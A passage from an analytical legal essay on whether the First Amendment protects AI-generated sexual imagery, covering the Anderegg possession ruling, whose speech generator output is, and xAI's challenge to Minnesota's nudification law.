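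State courts will have to decide the same question under their own laws. In January 2026 prosecutors in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, charged a 20-year-old Illinois man with three counts of possession under a new state law on virtual images. The defence has raised constitutional objections, according to *Illinois man charged under Wisconsin AI child porn law* (Ramirez, 2026). Wisconsin is in the Seventh Circuit, but its state courts can disagree with that court about the First Amendment until the Supreme Court rules. Prosecutors say the man used photographs as well as an AI generator, and *Anderegg* would not help him if the pictures show recognisable children.

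### Judge Lee asks for guidance

Judge Lee wrote the court's opinion and also a concurrence, which Judge Kolar joined but Judge Pryor did not. He agreed that the Seventh Circuit had to follow the 2002 decision, but he thought lower courts would benefit from "additional guidance" if an appropriate case arose.

Lee recalled Justice Thomas's 2002 warning that technology might one day make the laws against real CSAM impossible to enforce. Lee wrote that, according to some experts, that day may have arrived. He quoted a July 2025 *New York Times* article that said AI tools had only recently become good enough to fool the human eye. He also cited warnings that offenders may make photographs of real abuse look computer-generated.

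If people may keep synthetic images at home, offenders have more reason to disguise real ones as synthetic. But a disguised photograph of real abuse is still CSAM, and banning synthetic images would not make the disguise easier to detect. A ban would let prosecutors convict the owner without proving that the child was real, as long as they could prove the picture obscene.

Lee also suggested that a market for synthetic images could increase demand for real CSAM as training data, a point the government had not raised. He accepted that the record was too thin to evaluate any of these issues.

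*Anderegg* is a poor case for testing Thomas's concern because the government conceded that the pictures did not show a real child, so neither side had to prove where they came from. A better case would have a defendant with realistic images of unknown origin, experts who disagreed about them, and evidence that prosecutors were losing or abandoning similar cases.

### What the report counts show

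In 2023 NCMEC's CyberTipline received about 36.2 million reports, of which roughly 4,700 were flagged as involving AI-generated material, according to NAAG. That is about one report in 7,700. The figure is almost certainly out of date, since generators have become much better and easier to use since then.

The CyberTipline counts reports, and one report may concern a single picture or a large collection. The number of reports flagged as involving AI also depends on whether anyone noticed that AI was used. Pfefferkorn expected platforms to report computer-generated and real CSAM alike, even though courts have to treat them differently. As AI images become more realistic, more of them could be reported without a flag, which would make the flagged count too low.

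A count of AI-generated material can also combine images that differ in legal status. The Star Tribune's *AI-generated images depicting child sexual abuse turning up in more Minnesota criminal cases* describes a school recess and traffic monitor whom federal prosecutors charged with using AI to make sexual images from photographs he took of pupils. The images in his case count as AI-generated, but they involve real children, so they are not evidence of whether the 2002 rule for invented children still works. The number of fully synthetic images would help a court, but investigators often cannot identify those images until they have searched for a real child.

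Drew Evans, who heads Minnesota's Bureau of Criminal Apprehension, told the Star Tribune that AI adds to the volume of material and makes a difficult caseload "even more unmanageable". His officers have to decide which reports to handle first. Lee cited similar statements from NCMEC, which said that even images without a real child strain police resources and make it harder to identify real victims. These people know the work and are probably right that the burden is real, but their accounts don't measure how many hours go into searching for invented children. Lee called his data on the burden "recent", although both NCMEC sources he cited dated from March 2024, more than two years before the ruling.

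A court applying Thomas's approach would need evidence of failed prosecutions, and a rise in reports is not such evidence. Prater's conviction on the real CSAM charges shows that prosecutors can still win when a defendant has both real and AI-generated images, but one conviction doesn't show how many cases they decided not to bring.

### Should the Supreme Court revisit the rule?

In response to *Anderegg*, two law scholars at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, urged the Supreme Court to revisit the issue. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argued that the 2002 Court could not have imagined AI-generated CSAM at scale, and that the arrival of such material at least justifies reconsidering the Court's reasoning. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, thought *Anderegg* showed that the justices need to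 clarify obscenity and CSAM law for generative AI.

Lyons is right that realistic images can now be made on a much larger scale. In 2002 a convincing picture required a skilled artist and expensive software, whereas Anderegg allegedly made thousands at home. But the justices had already considered realistic virtual images, and Kennedy assumed they could be indistinguishable from real ones when he answered the argument about markets.

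The large number of AI images also makes the problems of proof and police time raised in 2002 more serious, because investigators have more pictures to check. It adds much less to the argument that viewing leads to abuse, which depends on how people respond to the images.

The Supreme Court could reverse *Anderegg* without changing the 2002 rule by holding that *Stanley* does not protect obscene images of children, real or invented. That holding would restore the possession charge and leave non-obscene synthetic images protected. Calvert's title calls for modifying an exception to obscenity law, which fits this approach better than a general attack on the 2002 decision. The holding would still weaken *Stanley*, because that case was about the privacy of the home, and the justices would have to explain why the content of a picture now matters.

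Changing the 2002 rule itself would have much wider effects, because it could allow bans on realistic images that are not obscene, including some from serious films and books. Congress already tried to ban such images with the "indistinguishable" clause in federal law, but prosecutors did not use it against Anderegg, so his case gives the justices little reason to rule on it.

*Restoring Obscenity Regulation in an Internet Age* (Candeub, 2026), a Heritage Foundation report that supports stricter rules, suggested that *Paxton* may be a sign that judges are more open to controlling pornography. But the age checks in *Paxton* still let adults in, so the case is weak evidence of whether the same justices would let police punish an adult for what he keeps at home.

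Civil-liberties writers had objected to possession bans before the Seventh Circuit ruled. In 2024 the libertarian magazine Reason criticised an early version of AB 1831 in *A Constitutionally Dubious California Bill Would Ban Possession of AI-Generated Child Pornography*. The bill required AI images to be obscene, which avoided a conflict with the 2002 decision, but Reason pointed out that *Stanley* protects people who merely possess obscene material. The Seventh Circuit later accepted essentially the same argument against the federal offence. News From The States warned separately that state laws covering any sexual image of a person who appears to be under 18 might conflict with the 2002 decision.

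The defenders of the current rule have the better argument on the evidence so far. Prosecutors can already charge people who make, receive or share obscene synthetic images, so a possession offence would add only cases where they can prove none of those things. The government has not shown that it is losing CSAM cases because of synthetic images, and research has not established the link between viewing and offending that the Court required in 2002. Good evidence that defendants with real CSAM regularly escape conviction would change this assessment, but it would justify a narrow exception to *Stanley* before it justified abandoning the 2002 rule.

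*7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count* (2026), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog about AI and the law, predicted that the case would probably reach the Supreme Court. Under the deadlines described by Cockle Legal Briefs, which prepares court filings, the government had 90 days, until November 23, 2026, to ask for review. A justice can extend that period, typically by no more than 60 days, and a request for rehearing in the Seventh Circuit would have delayed its start. In early December it was unclear whether the government had taken any of these steps.

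## Does the First Amendment protect what an image generator makes?

Prosecutors charged Anderegg, Whorley and Seaton over particular pictures that the men had allegedly made, received or kept. A refusal mandate instead orders a company to build or run its software so that it never produces certain pictures, and the company can break the law even if no user is charged. To challenge the mandate under the First Amendment, the company has to show that the mandate restricts somebody's speech. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) named three candidates: the technology company, the person prompting the AI and the person receiving the result. A state can answer that nobody is speaking, because the law regulates a product.

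The answer matters little for an obscene picture, because a state may ban people from making or distributing it, whoever the speaker is. The same is true of a morphed image of a real child in the circuits that treat such images as unprotected. But a filter also blocks lawful pictures, such as a panel of a graphic memoir or a realistic scene for a film about abuse. How easily a state can justify blocking those pictures depends on whose speech they are.

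### The user

The simplest answer is that people speak through a generator as photographers speak through a camera. The user chooses the subject, revises the request and decides which result to keep or publish. At least one court has applied the First Amendment this way to published AI work. In October 2024 federal trial judge John Mendez blocked most of a California law on deceptive election content at the request of a man who had made an AI parody of Kamala Harris. Mendez called most of the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel" (Emmons, *Judge blocks Gavin Newsom's AI censorship bill as violation of First Amendment*). He treated the parody as its maker's speech, although software had produced part of it.

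A refusal mandate takes effect before there is anything to publish, but courts have protected that stage too. In *ACLU v. Alvarez* (2012), the Seventh Circuit held that the First Amendment covers recording police officers in public, because a right to publish a recording would mean little if the state could ban making it. The same reasoning applies to generating a picture.

The First Amendment has never required authorship, and a bookseller can claim its protection for novels he did not write. This is a reply to the objection that the user of an image generator contributes too little to be protected. Someone who types ten words does leave the faces, lighting and composition to the model, and the US Copyright Office has said that a prompt alone does not make its writer the author of the result. The objection has more force against a one-button nudification service, where the user uploads a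 photograph and decides nothing else.

### The developer

Developers can argue that their software is itself speech. The main cases challenged export rules from the 1990s that required a licence to post encryption programs online. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program. It reasoned that programmers use source code to exchange ideas. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules, so the opinion is not binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor's challenge to the same rules, the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code but said courts must also consider what the code does.

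In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a magazine publisher had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that the program was speech. But it applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress was concerned with what the program did, not with any idea it conveyed, and it upheld an order to take the program down.

These cases fit image models imperfectly, because programmers read source code but nobody reads the billions of numbers in a trained model to learn what its developer thinks. A state could cite *Corley* and argue that it, too, is regulating what software does rather than what it expresses. But the law in *Corley* applied no matter which film the DVD program unlocked, whereas a refusal mandate applies only because of what a picture would show. *Corley* would therefore support a rule about how developers secure their models better than a rule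 about what the models may depict.

Developers can also argue that they are editors. Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large social media platforms remove or demote users' posts, and an industry group, NetChoice, challenged both. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court's majority that a company engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's speech. She relied on cases about newspapers, cable channels and a Boston parade whose organisers had excluded a gay and lesbian group. Facebook and YouTube accept most of what users post, but she thought excluding even a few kinds of message was an editorial choice. The Court sent both cases back to lower courts without deciding them. Justice Samuel Alito called Kagan's discussion of editorial choice nonbinding, but lower courts are unlikely to ignore it.

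A developer who writes a content policy and trains a model to follow it makes similar choices. *Moody* most clearly helps a developer who wants to refuse. If a state ordered a company to generate sexual images against its own policy, the company could compare itself to the parade organisers. A refusal mandate overrides a decision to allow an image. The principle should cover that too, since a newspaper can object both to a ban on printing an article and to an order to print one. But the developer has to show that it was expressing something by allowing the image.

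A company may have difficulty showing that its image generator's output is its own protected expression. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court said it was not considering feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", and a generator that draws whatever each user requests looks a lot like such a feed. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, concurring, thought the First Amendment protects people who decide which posts to remove and write an algorithm to find them. She was less sure about owners who tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let the tool determine what counts as hateful. By her reasoning, a company that deliberately permits artistic nudity has a better claim than one whose model produces it because nobody considered the subject.

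Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticises an August ruling by a federal trial court in San Jose that protected platforms' decisions to block content but not their decisions to recommend it. If other courts extend that distinction to generators, developers could have strong protection for their filters but little for their output, which would not help a company trying to stop a mandate that its generator refuse certain requests.

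Even a company that counts as an editor can lose a First Amendment case. EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, an analysis by a privacy group, stresses that most of the justices would let states regulate curation for a valid reason. Texas lost in *Moody* because it wanted to change the political balance of what people saw. Protecting real children from sexual images of themselves is a much stronger reason to regulate.

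### The viewer

The First Amendment also protects the right to receive speech, whether or not the sender has rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, so it did not matter whether the foreign senders had any.

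A Florida trial court accepted a similar argument about AI in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a mother sued a chatbot company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Judge Anne Conway noted that a chatbot is not a person with constitutional rights, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive the output. She compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to argue for the rights of young male customers. Goldman found this puzzling in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, because the company's own First Amendment role was unclear if it did not claim to be the publisher.

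A challenger would probably find it easiest to rely on the viewer's rights, because then nobody has to decide how much of a picture came from the user and how much from the model. The Seventh Circuit took this approach in *Anderegg* without saying so. It applied *Stanley* to AI images because a man was keeping them at home, and did not consider whose speech they were.

The viewer's right does not cover getting obscene material from a company, and it gives a user no claim against a company that refuses a request under its own policy.

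### Nobody

In *Garcia*, the company still had to show that its chatbot's output was speech, and Conway was "not prepared to hold" that it was. The company had compared its chatbot to video games and social media, but she said it had not explained how the chatbot was like them, or why words that a language model strings together are speech. She let most of the suit go ahead as a case about a defective product.

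Her ruling is weak authority. Goldman points out that she limited it with the words "at this stage", which left the company free to try again. A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal this kind of ruling immediately, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free-speech group FIRE. FIRE urged a quick appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) because early decisions about a new medium can become the default for decades. The parties later settled.

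Commentators disagree. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called Conway's answer unfortunate. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argued that AI output is speech, not conduct, and that the alternative to protecting it is letting the government decide what AI may produce. That is a good reason to want protection, but it does not prove that the Constitution provides it. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, argued instead that courts should hold the companies accountable because chatbots increasingly cause real harm.

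A court could accept Bhardwaj's conclusion and still treat output as speech, because people are often liable for what they say. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed to end a defamation case over false statements by its AI. If Google loses, it will be because the statements fall into an unprotected category of speech, and a court could treat an obscene AI picture the same way.

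The product argument is weaker for pictures than for chatbots. The Supreme Court has long treated pictures as speech, and in 2002 it protected sexual images that artists had made on computers. A state could reply that AI pictures are made by a model rather than an artist, but a person still requests and views them.

Calling something a product doesn't remove it from the First Amendment, since novels and films are products too. The Supreme Court protected video games in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), and in a 1983 case brought by a Minneapolis newspaper it struck down a special tax on paper and ink. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* describes the state's nudification law as aimed at "tools", but paper and ink are also tools. A state can apply ordinary safety rules to a generator that leaks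 its users' photographs, but a law is harder to call an ordinary safety rule when the defect is that the generator draws a forbidden subject.

The label also matters because manufacturers can be liable for a defective product even if they were careful. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court refused to let Los Angeles punish a bookseller for stocking an obscene book without proof that he knew what was in it. Otherwise, it reasoned, booksellers would stock only what they had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful books. An operator liable for every bad output would have the same reason to block lawful ones too.

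If courts accepted the product argument, the effects would reach well beyond sexual images. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* advises journalists who use language models to consider what the debate means for their own First Amendment protection.

### How the answer determines the test

The table assumes a mandate that covers some lawful pictures, such as sexual images of invented minors that are not obscene.

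| Whose speech is it? | Likely test |
|---|---|
| The user's | Strict scrutiny, because the state is restricting a person's speech for its content |
| The developer's, as a writer of code | Intermediate scrutiny if the court sees a rule about what software does, strict scrutiny if it sees a rule about what pictures show |
| The developer's, as an editor | Probably strict scrutiny, though *Moody* did not decide |
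| The viewer's | Strict scrutiny, unless the court considers the burden incidental |
| Nobody's | Rational basis, which nearly every law passes |

A challenger needs only one of the first four answers to avoid rational-basis review, and a company can argue for its users' rights alongside its own. A court would therefore probably apply strict scrutiny to a mandate written this broadly. In *Paxton*, the U.S. Supreme Court said it had held only once that a speech law triggered strict scrutiny and passed, in a 2010 case about support for foreign terrorist organisations.

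The challenger must also decide how much of the law to attack, and *Moody* made facial challenges harder to win. The U.S. Supreme Court threw out both lower-court decisions because the judges had considered only services like Facebook's News Feed, and not how the laws might affect Gmail, customer reviews on Etsy or payments on Venmo. A challenger must go through everything a law covers and show that the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. Barrett called this "a daunting, if not impossible, task" for laws that cover many kinds of service, and advised companies to bring as-applied challenges.

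A refusal mandate might cover chatbots, photo editors, film studios' software and websites that exist only to nudify people. A company could prove that the mandate blocks serious art on its own service and still lose a facial challenge if the law applies mostly to nudification sites.

### Does *Paxton* make a mandate easier to defend?

States will want to use *Paxton*, the age-check case, to argue for intermediate scrutiny. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, called the law's burden on adults incidental. He reasoned that a state's power to keep sexual material from minors includes "the ordinary and appropriate means" of exercising it, and that shops have long asked customers for proof of age. He compared the law to a ban on destroying draft cards, which the Court upheld in 1968 even though some people burned their cards in protest.

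A state could adapt this argument to say that because it may ban obscene images, it may also require a generator to block them, and that any lawful images the filter also blocks are an incidental loss.

The comparison fails at an important point, because adults in Texas could still see the material after proving their age. Thomas distinguished four earlier cases, about telephone messages, cable television and the internet, because the laws in them had banned speech for adults outright. A user whose request a generator refuses cannot overcome the refusal by showing identification, because no document proves that a scene belongs in a serious film.

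Thomas also limited the reasoning to speech that the First Amendment only partly protects, such as material that is obscene for minors but not for adults. He agreed with the dissent that for fully protected speech, it makes no difference whether a law bans or merely burdens it. Under the 2002 decision, adults have full protection for synthetic images that are not obscene, so *Paxton* does not justify a law that denies such images to everyone.

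History is also a problem for the states. Thomas relied heavily on the long, unchallenged practice of checking age in shops, but there is no comparable tradition of requiring the makers of cameras or drawing software to block particular subjects.

A state would have a better case if its mandate covered only unprotected pictures and required companies to take reasonable steps to block them. Any lawful pictures blocked would then be filtering mistakes, and a court might call that burden on speech incidental. Letting users quickly contest a refusal would make the law look more like an age check. Intermediate scrutiny would still limit the state's choice of method. For example, Texas conceded in *Paxton* that it could not demand an affidavit from each visitor's biological parent.

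Kagan objected in dissent that the First Amendment "prevents making speech hard, as well as banning it outright". Cato Institute's *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* likewise criticised the majority for allowing different tests for burdens and bans. But that distinction would help a company fighting a refusal mandate, since the mandate is much closer to a ban than to a burden.

### Could the Court create a new unprotected category?

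A state could avoid most of these difficulties if the Supreme Court placed realistic sexual images of invented children outside the First Amendment. *Stevens*, the 2010 case about videos of animal cruelty, makes that unlikely. The government had proposed that courts decide whether to protect a kind of speech by weighing its value against its harm to society. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for eight justices, called that idea "startling and dangerous". In his view, the unprotected categories are those that have historically been unprotected, and neither Congress nor a court may add one just because the speech seems worthless.

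In *Stevens*, Roberts left room for categories of speech that the law has always treated as unprotected but that no court has yet identified. A year later, in *Brown*, California argued that states could ban the sale of violent video games to minors, but the Court found no tradition of restricting children's access to depictions of violence. A government defending a new category for synthetic images would have to show a long practice of punishing non-obscene sexual pictures of imaginary children. *Ferber* is not evidence of that practice, because its reasoning depended on the abuse of real children.

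After *Stevens*, Congress passed a narrower ban on videos of extreme animal cruelty that are also obscene, and the Fifth Circuit upheld it in 2014. Congress had taken much the same approach to synthetic images in 2003. A mandate that relied on obscenity would not require courts to recognize a new category of unprotected speech.

### Is a required filter a prior restraint?

A prior restraint stops speech before any court has judged it. Courts are more suspicious of these restraints than of punishment afterwards, because the public never sees what the censor removed, but they allow some. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state could require a board to approve films before they were shown only if the board went to court quickly, bore the burden of proof and got a prompt decision.

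An image generator refuses a request in seconds and may give no reason, and no judge reviews the refusal. The nearest precedent is *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert* (2004), about a Pennsylvania law that required internet providers to block websites containing CSAM. In trying to block fewer than 400 sites, the providers also blocked more than 1.1 million innocent ones. A federal trial judge struck the law down, partly because it imposed a prior restraint without adequate procedures. A modern image filter should be more accurate than the providers' crude methods, but the user would still not get a hearing.

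The state can reasonably argue that a typical mandate is not a prior restraint. In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court used that term for orders that forbid particular communications in advance, and distinguished them from later penalties. A typical mandate would penalise a company after its generator had produced a forbidden picture. No official would review any request, and the company would choose its own filter, as a publisher's lawyer might cut a risky page.

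That answer works better against the company than against its users, who never receive the image. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of objectionable books and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban anything, but the distributors stopped selling the books. The Supreme Court treated this as a system of prior restraint, so a state cannot always avoid the rule by having a private company do the blocking.

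In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order against future issues of a newspaper, which nobody had written yet. A state would therefore be drawing a weak distinction if it added that the earlier cases involved finished books and films, while a refused picture does not exist yet.

A court would probably find the mandate a prior restraint if an agency had to approve a model before release or supplied a list of requests to block. It probably would not if the law only imposed penalties afterwards, although it could still find that the law makes companies block too much lawful speech.

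### What no appeals court has decided

The Supreme Court has settled that pictures are speech, that obscene ones lack protection, and that a synthetic image is not CSAM merely because it looks real. No appeals court appears to have ruled on whether a generator's output is somebody's speech, whether a model's parameters can count as speech as source code can, or whether a state may require a generator to refuse requests for sexual images of minors. *Anderegg* concerned the narrower question of a man's right to keep pictures.

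Trial courts are beginning to face the issue. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a dispute over whether the First Amendment protects OpenAI from a claim that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan an attack at Florida State University. In xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudification law, Judge Donovan Frank declined to block the law in September 2026 and left the constitutional issues, which he called "complex," for later, Scarcella reported for Reuters.

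On October 2 the Eighth Circuit paused that law while xAI appeals. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. The judges may have doubted that the law complies with the First Amendment or accepted another of xAI's arguments, so the order is not evidence that they consider AI images speech.

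## What happened when Minnesota required generators to block images?

Minnesota's House File 1606, which the Eighth Circuit paused in October 2026, appears to be the closest thing to a refusal mandate that a federal court has examined. It makes a company liable when people use its software to undress a real person in a picture. The state House passed it 132 to 1 and the Senate 65 to 0, and Governor Tim Walz signed it on May 7, 2026. Legislators let companies decide how to comply, but in practice a company that offers an image generator has to make it refuse or block these pictures.

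### What the law forbids

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software or service from letting users access, download or use it to "nudify" a picture or video, or from nudifying one for them. It also bans advertising such a service, but it does not penalize users. The law clearly covers an operator like xAI, which runs Grok. It may not cover a developer who has released an open-weight model, because that developer may still own the software but no longer controls how people use it.

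A nudified picture shows an intimate part that an original, unaltered picture of an identifiable person did not show. It must also be realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to the identifiable person. A person is identifiable if they or anyone else can recognise them from the picture, or if personal information appears with it.

The term "intimate part" covers more than nudity. Minnesota took the definition from its criminal law on sexual assault. The Minnesota Attorney General's press release *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026) quotes it as "the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, or breast". The bill as first introduced, the Minnesota Legislature's *Minnesota House Bill HF1606* (2025), instead used the definition in the state's civil law on sexual deepfakes, whose shorter list leaves out the inner thigh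 and the buttocks.

Because of that change, a picture of someone in swimwear can count as nudified, and the state accepts this. In the state's main brief, the Minnesota Attorney General wrote that the law applies when software alters a photograph of a fully clothed person to show them in a Speedo, but not to a photograph of a competitive swimmer who chose to wear one.

On that reading, the law covers many of the bikini edits that Grok users made the previous winter, including some that federal CSAM law may not cover. Minnesota's law applies equally to images of adults and children, and it has no exception for consent or artistic value.

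In other ways the law is narrower than the federal ban on morphed images. It leaves out crude composites, because they would not fool a reasonable person. It may also leave out a new version of an existing abuse photograph if the original already showed the child undressed, although federal law bans that picture. The text does not make clear whether the law applies when a user supplies only a real classmate's name and description. The word "generated" suggests that it does, but the comparison with an "original unaltered image" fits an uploaded photograph better. The law does not cover fully synthetic images, however explicit, because they show no identifiable person.

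The law exempts services that require "technical skill", which it defines as "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment" by a human who directs or shapes the output. The text never mentions AI, so this exemption distinguishes Grok from an ordinary photo editor. The exemption depends on what the service requires, regardless of what a particular user contributes. It therefore doesn't cover Grok even when an artist spends a week refining prompts, because someone else could use Grok to nudify a photograph with one sentence. A traditional photo editor with a one-click AI function could lose the exemption for that function.

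### Half a million dollars per use

A person shown in a nudified picture can sue the company for up to three times their actual damages, including damages for mental anguish, and can also seek punitive damages and legal fees. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. These penalties go into an account for victims of crime, according to *Act Summary* by state House analysts Davis and Pampuch (2026).

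Neither the state nor a private plaintiff has to prove that the company knew about the picture or was careless. xAI called this strict liability in its complaint, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). A company that forbids nudification and filters for it is still liable if a user gets past the filter.

xAI's lawyers calculated what this could cost. If users created 100,000 prohibited images, the maximum penalty would be 100,000 times $500,000, or "an eye-popping $50 billion", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk's xAI sues Minnesota over nation's first AI 'nudification' law* (2026). A judge could impose far less, and the law counts uses, which may not match the number of pictures. But 100,000 is not a far-fetched number for a service whose users generated an estimated three million sexualised images in eleven days. Even the 23,000 of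 those that appeared to show children would come to $11.5 billion at the maximum rate, if they all met the definition. A company that is deciding how strictly to filter has to plan for a bad outcome, so the maximum can affect its decision even if no judge ever imposes it.

A Minnesota court can hear a private suit if either party resides in the state. A Minnesotan could try to sue over a picture that a user in another state made, so a company that blocked only its Minnesota users would still face some risk.

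Legislators also left in place Section 230, the federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. xAI could argue that its users are responsible for the pictures. That defence is weaker for Grok than for a website that only hosts pictures, because Grok generates them.

### xAI's objections

When xAI sued on July 27, it accepted that Minnesota has an interest in stopping people from distributing AI-generated nude images of real people without their consent. But it complained that the law "extends far beyond that goal", Fortune (2026) reported. Its two main First Amendment claims were that the law is overbroad because it bans many lawful pictures, and that it discriminates by content because a picture is illegal only if it shows certain parts of the body.

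To support its overbreadth claim, xAI listed pictures it thought the law would wrongly ban, including politicians in a boxing ring or a reflecting pool and a male politician as a shirtless strongman. The law would cover the last example only if "breast" includes a man's bare chest, which the definition does not rule out. xAI also pointed out that an adult cannot use Grok to make a nude picture of herself, and that the law has no exceptions for political, journalistic, medical or other valuable work.

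xAI argued as well that Minnesota had less restrictive options. The state could punish people who share these pictures, using its own deepfake law and the federal Take It Down Act, instead of stopping companies from letting anyone make them. The company also objected to strict liability, because it punishes providers that ban nudification and enforce the ban.

The US Justice Department filed a statement in support of xAI's challenge on August 18. According to Constantin, the department took no side on whether the judge should grant an injunction. It argued that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state regulation could slow the AI industry. The filing gives xAI political support but adds little to its constitutional case. States often go further than Congress, and doing so does not by itself violate the First Amendment. The risk of slowing the industry is a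 reason for legislators to hesitate, but it has no obvious bearing on whether the pictures are protected speech.

### Minnesota's defence

The state's lawyers stressed the danger to children. The bill's chief author, Representative Jessica Hanson, had told a House committee in February that nudification apps help sexual predators and harm children in particular. Three women testified that a man they had trusted made sexual pictures of them, and one said he had done the same to more than 80 others. Another warned that a 12-year-old could make such a picture of a classmate in the time it takes to walk between classes.

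Legislators also received material about tenth-grade girls whose classmates had circulated fake pictures of them. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children had received more than 440,000 reports that flagged AI-generated CSAM by June 2025, compared with about 4,700 in all of 2023, and legislators were given this count too. It shows a growing problem, but it does not separate nudified photographs of real children from other material, so it does not show how much of the problem this law would address. The witnesses described what had happened to them when they were adults, which helps explain why legislators did not limit the law to minors.

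In the lawsuit, the state needed to show that it could constitutionally ban most of what the law covers. It cited *Ferber* for sexual images of children and *Miller* for obscene images. For sexual images of adults who have not consented, it cited *State v. Casillas* (2020), in which the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a law against sharing private sexual images without consent.

These precedents help the state less than its lawyers suggested. In *Anderson*, the Eighth Circuit upheld punishment for a morphed image of a child only after applying strict scrutiny. *Casillas* also upheld a law under strict scrutiny, and it concerned real pictures. Both decisions support the view that protecting the person in the picture is a compelling interest. But the defendants in both had shared the pictures themselves, while xAI may be liable for a picture it tried to prevent and did not know about.

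xAI had argued that the state has a weaker interest in stopping people from making a picture than in stopping them from sharing it. The state gave a good answer, which is that Grok shares the picture when it delivers it to the user. That makes the company a distributor in a way that a man with a pencil, or with a model on his own laptop, is not. The state also argued that nudification injures a person's dignity as soon as the picture exists. That argument would justify a broader ban, but it has less support in the Supreme Court's decisions.

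### Who has to count the pictures?

The state's best argument was about the burden of proof. xAI challenged the whole law before anyone had enforced it, so under *Moody* it had to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. The state objected that xAI had described some sympathetic examples without estimating how many people make such images. Some of those examples, such as colouring pages and restored family photographs, fall outside the law.

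The state contrasted this with figures from xAI's own complaint. In 2026 the company had suspended 50,000 accounts and made more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and police had made 244 arrests. These figures show serious misuse of Grok, but they count accounts, reports and arrests rather than images, and some of the reports may concern material the Minnesota law does not cover. A court would need to know how many images meet the law's definition, and how many of those the state is not allowed to ban.

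The outcome of xAI's facial challenge may depend on how a court treats fake pictures of real adults in swimwear. If many of the covered pictures show adults in bikinis they never wore, most are neither obscene nor nude, and *Casillas* does not clearly apply to them. The women in the pictures may still feel humiliated, and the challenge probably fails if the court thinks that humiliation justifies a ban. But if the court thinks the pictures are protected, the state's broad definition could lead it to strike down the law, including the parts that protect children from much worse.

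A state court could solve this problem by reading "intimate part" narrowly, much as Ohio's highest court did to save the statute in *Osborne*. Minnesota's lawyers asked the federal judge to refer any question about the term's meaning to the Minnesota Supreme Court. But they also argued that the law is meant to cover the Speedo example, which made a narrow reading harder to obtain.

### Can people make the same picture another way?

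Minnesota also argued that the law bans a technology and leaves people free to express the same ideas by other means. Someone who wants a picture of a shirtless politician can use Photoshop, and an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. The state relied on *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024), in which a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a ban on tools that break the digital locks on copyrighted works such as films. The judges compared selling such tools to selling lock picks for breaking into bookstores. They were not troubled that a teacher might want to unlock a DVD to show a scene in class, because the teacher could play the disc and fast-forward to the scene.

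The comparison works for some pictures, but less well when the alternative is expensive or unwelcome. An actor might agree to a digital nude scene because she does not want to undress in front of a camera, and a satirist without Photoshop skills may not be able to make the picture at all. Like *Corley*, *Green* also differs from this case because the law there applied regardless of which film was on the disc. A court is therefore likely to find that Minnesota's law regulates content, and to apply strict scrutiny to any part that covers protected speech.

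The state also argued that the law does not cover satire, because a nudified picture has to be believable and a reasonable viewer does not take parody for fact. But the law's test is only whether a viewer would believe that the body part belongs to the person. A viewer can know that a senator never fought in a boxing ring and still believe that the chest in the picture is his. The law may therefore cover photorealistic satire, though not obvious cartoons.

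Minnesota also disputed xAI's right to bring the case. It argued that a generator is a tool and that the company has no speech of its own at stake. It also argued that xAI cannot sue on its users' behalf, because it forbids them to nudify people and has sued some who did. The second argument is sound for pictures xAI already bans, but not for pictures the law forbids and xAI would allow, or for harmless pictures a stricter filter would block by mistake. The company and its users both want those to stay available.

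### The rulings

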